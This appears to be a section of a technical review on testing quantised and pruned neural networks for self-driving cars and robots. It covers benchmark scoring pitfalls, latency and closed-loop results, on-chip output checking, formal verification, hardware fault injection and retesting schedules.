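Many closed-loop studies use Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula for the benchmark's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of a route completed by a penalty factor for each violation, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. A car that commits no violations but stops for good after 42% of the route gets the same score. Engineers should therefore look at collisions and completion separately.

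Test protocols also differ in their rules for slow driving. The network Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under one protocol and 73.86 under another, so a compressed network and its original need to be tested under exactly the same protocol.

*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes further problems with Bench2Drive. Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still, so a compressed network that freezes could appear to drive more smoothly. This may explain why UniAD's comfort score rose from 0.43 to 0.64 in Ji and colleagues' tests when its occupancy and motion-prediction modules were removed, even though its driving score nearly halved. The benchmark's default controller can also steer towards the next point on the route instead of using the model's own steering, which might hide steering errors caused by compression.

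### FlashDrive

Alpamayo 1.5 takes 717 milliseconds to plan one path on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics card. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, cut this to 151 milliseconds with five changes:

- They compiled and merged software operations, which should not change the result.
- They reused earlier computations for camera images that the model had already processed.
- They added a small model that drafts several words of the explanation at once for the large model to check.
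- They skipped four of the eight steps in which the model refines its path, and reused an earlier step's result instead.
- They quantised the vision and language part to W4A8.

The path-planning module stayed at 16-bit precision because its outputs are the most sensitive to numerical error. It also needed fine-tuning to work with reused computations. Reuse raised the best-of-six trajectory error from 0.77 to 0.96 metres without fine-tuning, but only to 0.79 metres with it.

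In the table, the three middle rows each add one change to the faster software. Errors are in metres over 6.4 seconds.

| Version | Time per plan | Error, one path | Error, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 717 ms | 1.705 | 0.767 |
| Faster software | 513 ms | 1.673 | 0.770 |
| + reused images | 356 ms | 1.697 | 0.791 |
| + drafted explanations | 401 ms | 1.633 | 0.777 |
| + skipped refinement steps | 450 ms | 1.536 | 0.812 |
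| All of the above | 176 ms | 1.563 | 0.850 |
| All of the above, with W4A8 | 151 ms | 1.573 | 0.844 |

Quantisation accounted for only 25 of the 566 milliseconds saved and changed the errors by at most 0.01 metres. That change is within the noise, since the faster software alone shifted the single-path error by 0.03 metres. The 0.08-metre rise in the best-of-six error came from the other changes. FlashDrive is therefore good evidence that W4A8 did little harm on recorded data when the path module stayed in 16 bits, but this result may not hold if the whole model is quantised.

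#### The closed-loop figures

Li and colleagues also ran the original and the final version on 100 clips in AlpaSim, the simulator that Kim and colleagues used.

| Event | Original | FlashDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Left the road | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Faced the wrong way for its lane | 0.45 | 0.51 |

They conclude that the acceleration does not compromise safety, but 100 clips are too few to establish that. If the two versions had driven separate clips, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points for collisions and 7 for leaving the road, so both improvements could be chance. Both versions drove the same clips, which should make the comparison more precise, but working out how much more requires the number of clips in which only one version crashed. The wrong-way measure is noisy near junctions, and its rise could also be chance. They also did not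 run a closed-loop test that isolated the effect of quantisation.

Such rates depend heavily on the scenes. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the original model left the road in 7% of ordinary scenes and 26.5% of hard ones, compared with 41% here.

#### Why metres of delay and metres of error differ

At 30 metres per second, a car travels 21.5 metres in 717 milliseconds and 4.5 metres in 151 milliseconds. It would be wrong to weigh the 17 metres saved against the 0.08 metres of extra trajectory error.

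The model plans 6.4 seconds ahead, so the car can follow its last plan while it computes the next one. The 21.5 metres are therefore not an error in the car's position, and the delay matters little unless something unexpected appears. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s needs 75 metres to stop. If it starts braking 17 metres too late, it reaches the obstacle at about 51 km/h.

The 0.08-metre rise, however, is an average over 12,000 samples. If 1% of them accounted for the whole rise, their error would have grown by about 8 metres on average. The error is also measured only on whichever of six candidate paths came closest to what a human driver later did, which a car cannot know in advance.

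Weighing lost accuracy against faster reactions requires a closed-loop test in which the world keeps moving while the model computes. Li and colleagues present the shorter simulation step as a saving in computing time, which suggests that their simulation paused while the model computed. If so, their collision figures include no benefit from faster reactions.

The 151-millisecond figure is also for a single path. Six paths take 246 milliseconds, compared with 2,610 for the original. On a Jetson Thor, an embedded processor, one path takes 944 milliseconds instead of 3,770. A car travelling at 30 metres a second would cover 28 metres in 944 milliseconds.

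### Closed-loop tests that isolate compression

#### 8-bit UniAD and VAD

Ji and colleagues separated the effect of quantisation from that of faster software. They first ran UniAD (without its occupancy module) and VAD, a lighter network of the same type, through TensorRT. They then converted different parts of the networks to 8 bits with PTQ and drove the Bench2Drive routes again.

| Parts in 8 bits | UniAD, results per second | UniAD, driving score | VAD, results per second | VAD, driving score |
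|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 38.92 | 57.8 | 34.46 |
| Feature extraction | 28.3 | 36.59 | 69.9 | 34.95 |
| Later modules | 25 | 29.53 | 66.7 | 29.83 |
| Both | 31 | 29.57 | 71.4 | 28.80 |

Full quantisation lowered the driving score by 24% for UniAD and 16% for VAD. Almost all of the loss came from the later modules, which detect objects, predict their movements and plan the path. In BEVFormer, the backbone and encoder were the sensitive parts, although that test used fewer bits and measured detection instead of driving. A team that used detection scores alone to choose which layers to keep at 16 bits might therefore protect the wrong part of a driving network.

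Chance could explain the smaller differences. In a separate test of UniAD at fixed output rates, the score fell by 1.9 points, from 35.6 to 33.7, when the rate rose from three to five results a second. That drop is probably noise. The loss of 2.3 points from quantising feature extraction is about the same size, while the loss of over 9 points is much larger.

Any speed gained from quantisation had little effect on the scores. The simulator moves in steps of 0.05 seconds and repeats an old steering command only when a decision takes at least 0.1 seconds, and all eight versions averaged less than 0.05 seconds per decision. The differences in score therefore come mainly from lower precision.

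Running a network less often can be a better way to save power than quantising it. When Ji and colleagues slowed the unquantised UniAD from 22 to 10 results a second, power fell by 60%. The driving score fell by 2.8 points, less than a third of the loss from full quantisation. At four results a second, the loss was about as large as with full quantisation.

#### Stopping at a line and starting again

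Irfan and colleagues tested a much smaller network, but they tested it after every stage of compression. Their controller has about 74,000 parameters and turns the tracker's estimates into speed and steering commands for a simulated toy-sized car. They left the perception networks unchanged. Each version drove five courses eight times, and they set the pass limits before seeing any results.

| Version of the controller | Result |
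|---|---|
| Unpruned, 8-bit PTQ | Passed all five courses |
| 92% of parameters pruned | Failed all five |
| Pruned, then trained to imitate the original | Passed all five |
| Pruned and retrained, 16-bit | Passed all five |
| Pruned and retrained, 8-bit PTQ | Failed both courses with stop signs |
| Pruned and retrained, 8-bit QAT | Failed both courses with stop signs |

The two 8-bit versions of the pruned controller failed in opposite ways. The PTQ version stopped correctly about 0.2 metres before the line but often never moved again. A stationary car keeps receiving the same input, so a speed command of zero can repeat indefinitely. The QAT version drove through the line in four of eight runs on one course and seven of eight on the other. Irfan and colleagues suggest that small errors matter more where the controller must switch sharply between driving and stopping, but they did not establish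 the cause.

Judging each version by how closely its commands matched the original network's would have led to the wrong choice. The version that ran the stop line matched the original more closely than the one that froze, and the unpruned 8-bit version would have failed the comparison even though it passed every course.

The retraining data also mattered. When the pruned controller was retrained to imitate the original only on the hardest course, which combined pedestrians with a stop sign, it completed every run on the two stop-sign courses but none on the three easier ones. Retraining data therefore need to cover every manoeuvre the car must perform.

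These results come from one tiny network, and eight runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 31% at 95% confidence. But the tests are easy to reproduce, and any team can add scenes in which the car must stop, wait and set off again.

#### Errors over a sequence of actions

A quantised model can also complete its task while taking longer over it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DyQ-VLA*, studied models that turn images and instructions into movements of a robot arm. On one set of simulated tasks, a W4A8 version succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 97.0% for the 16-bit original, but it needed 186.4 steps per successful task instead of 159.7. Each step was 1.32 times faster, so the speed-up for the whole task was

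1.32 × 159.7 / 186.4 = 1.13

Another version, with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, was 1.10 times faster per step but slower over the whole task, because it needed even more corrections.

Quantisation increased the spread of the arm's position errors, and the model was much more sensitive to these errors at some steps than at others. Rotation errors drifted steadily in one direction even in the original model, and quantisation changed that pattern only slightly. Zheng and colleagues used more activation bits at the sensitive steps and fewer elsewhere, and subtracted an estimate of the drift. This raised the success rate to 97.8% and reduced the number of steps to 149.5.

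Robot arms work slowly and can often try again, but a car may get only one chance to brake. In a car, the signs that compression has degraded control would be extra steering corrections, drift within the lane and later braking. A driving test should record these as well as collisions, because they may change before the collision rate does.

### Checking the network on the vehicle's chip

Engineers often test a quantised network by simulating it on a desktop computer. The simulation rounds the values but still calculates in floating point. The compiler for the vehicle's chip then merges layers, chooses number formats that the chip supports and replaces some functions with lookup tables. Each of these steps can change the network's output.

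The accelerator that Que and colleagues used for their occupancy network accepts only scales that are powers of two. If a layer's ideal scale is 0.008, then 1/128 is slightly too small to cover the range, so the layer has to use 1/64, which makes the steps almost twice as large. The compiled image backbone matched its simulation exactly, but the whole network scored lower than its simulation, so checking the backbone alone would have missed the gap. Que and colleagues attribute the gap to the way the chip's tools quantised individual layers.

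#### Comparing the outputs

The team should feed the same prepared images to the simulation and the chip, record the values after each block, and find the first block where they differ. Integer operations should match bit for bit if both sides use the same scales and rounding rules. For other operations, the team should set a tolerance in advance. The team should then repeat the comparison starting from the raw camera files, because the vehicle may resize images or convert colours differently.

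Close agreement on average can hide errors concentrated in one class. When Que and colleagues compiled the last stage of their network for the chip, its output class matched that of the 32-bit version 97.3% of the time. Cyclists occupy so little of the scene that the remaining 2.7% could include all of them. Comparing the simulated network with the chip, using the paired count of lost and gained detections described earlier, would reveal this.

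Timing also needs a long test. In 100,000 runs of a small classifier, Que and colleagues found that the slowest run took up to 4.4 times as long as the typical one on a Jetson Orin and 1.44 times as long on their own board. They then tested their board with a stand-in for a full perception task, because the occupancy network is too slow. The stand-in typically took 95.5 milliseconds and missed a 100-millisecond deadline in 0.07% of frames. At ten images a second, that is about 25 late results an hour, but a test of a few hundred frames would probably show none.

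#### Formal equivalence checking

Testing compares two networks on chosen images, whereas formal equivalence checking tries to prove that they agree on every input in a set. For networks f and g, an input set X and a tolerance ε, the claim is

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X

One approach calculates the largest error that rounding could cause in each layer. With a scale of 0.007, each weight is off by at most 0.0035, so the sum for a neuron with 576 inputs of up to 1 could be off by as much as 576 × 0.0035 = 2.0. Independent rounding errors would typically add up to only about 0.05, so the bound is about 40 times larger than the typical error, and this gap grows with every layer.

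Exact methods avoid this by considering whether each ReLU passes its input on or returns zero. With 128 neurons there are 2¹²⁸ combinations. Solvers can rule out most of them, but the computation still grows quickly with network size, and published demonstrations have mostly used networks with hundreds or a few thousand neurons, such as those that recognize handwritten digits. A six-camera detector is far too large for these methods. The pruned controller in the stop-line tests, with 128 hidden neurons, is about the right size, but its smooth activation function would need a different method.

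Formal checks also require a precisely defined set of inputs, and nobody can specify the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Engineers can define narrower sets, such as all versions of one image in which each pixel changes by at most one brightness level. For perception, formal checks are more useful on individual components. For example, a designer can test every input pair of an 8-bit multiplier, and it may be possible to fully verify a small controller that follows the perception network.

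### Hardware faults in a compressed network

Radiation or a worn circuit can flip a bit in a chip's memory or logic. How much damage this does depends on the number format. The weight 0.82 from the first example becomes the integer 117 at 8 bits, with a scale of 0.007. Flipping its lowest bit changes the weight to 0.812, and flipping its sign bit changes it to −0.077. In the 32-bit floating-point version, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.82 into about 2.8 × 10³⁸, which would outweigh every other value in the layer. Integers limit the size of the error, although a wrong sign can still change a decision.

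In *Approximate Fault-Tolerant Neural Network Systems*, Traiola, Pappalardo and colleagues (2024) injected faults into a simulated accelerator running LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network, by flipping single bits in the weights as they entered the multipliers. They counted a fault as critical if it changed the network's answer or cut its confidence in that answer by more than 5%.

| Multiplier | Energy saving | Accuracy without faults | Critical faults |
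|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, 16-bit | – | 99.07% | 23.2% |
| Exact, 8-bit | 50% | 99.05% | 12.3% |
| Approximate, 2R5 | 52% | 99.06% | 17.3% |
| Approximate, 34P | 55% | 98.24% | 2.8% |
| Approximate, 2TE | 56% | 9.8% | 68.8% |

Two approximate multipliers had similar energy savings, but the slightly more accurate one had six times as many critical faults. A designer therefore can't infer fault tolerance from accuracy or energy savings. In the 34P circuit, 74% of the faults had no effect on the output, perhaps because the circuit doesn't use some of the bits they flipped.

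The benefit of 8-bit quantisation may not carry over to a detector. Traiola and colleagues conclude in their review that quantisation typically makes a fault's effect worse, though a faster network also produces more results between failures. They also cite tests in which faults reduced accuracy more on approximate accelerators than on exact ones.

Pruning probably both helps and hurts fault tolerance. A smaller network occupies less memory, so fewer faults hit it, but each remaining weight matters more. Networks that keep two weights in every group of four also store the position of each weight, and a flipped bit in a stored position would apply the weight to the wrong input. Fault tests on the original network therefore don't cover its compressed version. The team should inject faults into the compressed network after compilation and measure both missed pedestrians and changes in average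 accuracy.

### What monitors, other sensors and fallbacks can absorb

A watchdog can deal with late results. If Que and colleagues' board has no new result by the deadline, it publishes the previous map of occupied space, shifted to account for the car's movement and marked as old. In three test runs of 100,000 frames each, every output arrived within 110.2 milliseconds.

The old map is less accurate, and it omits any pedestrian who first appears in the late frame. With a map half a second old, the shortest interval the dataset allowed, the network found 11.6% of pedestrian cells, down from 14.8%. Que and colleagues acknowledge that both figures are far too low for a braking system. They estimate the average loss from late frames at only 0.003 percentage points, assuming that delays are unrelated to the scene.

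UniAD's delays depended on the scene because of the slow collision check described earlier. In Ji and colleagues' simulator, the original UniAD produced an average of 2.3 results a second but scored 2.2 points lower than the same network running at a steady one result a second. The difference is small enough to be chance, but engineers should still measure delay separately for scenes with obstacles.

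A second sensor catches fewer of the first sensor's misses if the two tend to fail together, as in the earlier fog example. Suppose compressed camera and lidar networks each miss 2% of encounters. If the misses are independent, both networks fail in 0.04% of encounters. If half of the camera's misses are also lidar misses, for instance because both networks miss small, distant objects, both fail in 1% of encounters, or 25 times as often. A team should run both networks on the same encounters and count the joint misses directly.

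A monitor that compares sensors also takes time to react. If it requires disagreement in three consecutive images, taken at ten a second, a car at 60 kilometres an hour travels 5 metres before the alarm sounds. A monitor can't restore information that no sensor network has reported. It would detect the car that froze at the stop line, since lack of progress is easy to spot, and could call for remote help. It probably wouldn't detect the other car's failure until that car had driven through the line.

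Fallbacks such as slowing down or stopping work for failures that the system can recognise in time, like a late result, a blocked camera or an implausible jump in position. They can't compensate for a network that repeatedly misses one kind of road user with high confidence, so all of those misses have to count against the accuracy budget.

### When to repeat the tests

A newly compressed network needs the full set of tests, though changes elsewhere in the vehicle may need only some of them. Irfan and colleagues recommend running the driving tests after every stage of compression, because testing only the final version can't show which stage removed an ability.

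| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, sparsity, bit widths or calibration data | All |
| New compiler or driver, identical outputs | Timing |
| New compiler or driver, different outputs | Timing, paired detection and closed-loop tests |
| New chip | All, including fault injection |
| New camera or mounting position | Activation ranges, paired detection and closed-loop tests |
| New tracker or planner | Closed-loop tests |

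Outputs should count as identical only if they match bit for bit on a large, fixed set of recordings that includes rare objects and bad weather. The team should store these recordings with the compiled network and its outputs, since the old compiler may no longer be available when someone needs to check a later version.

Timing tests should run on a system that has been busy for a while. When Que and colleagues started a run straight after other work on the same board, 0.67% of frames were late, almost ten times the rate after a clean start with the same network and chip.
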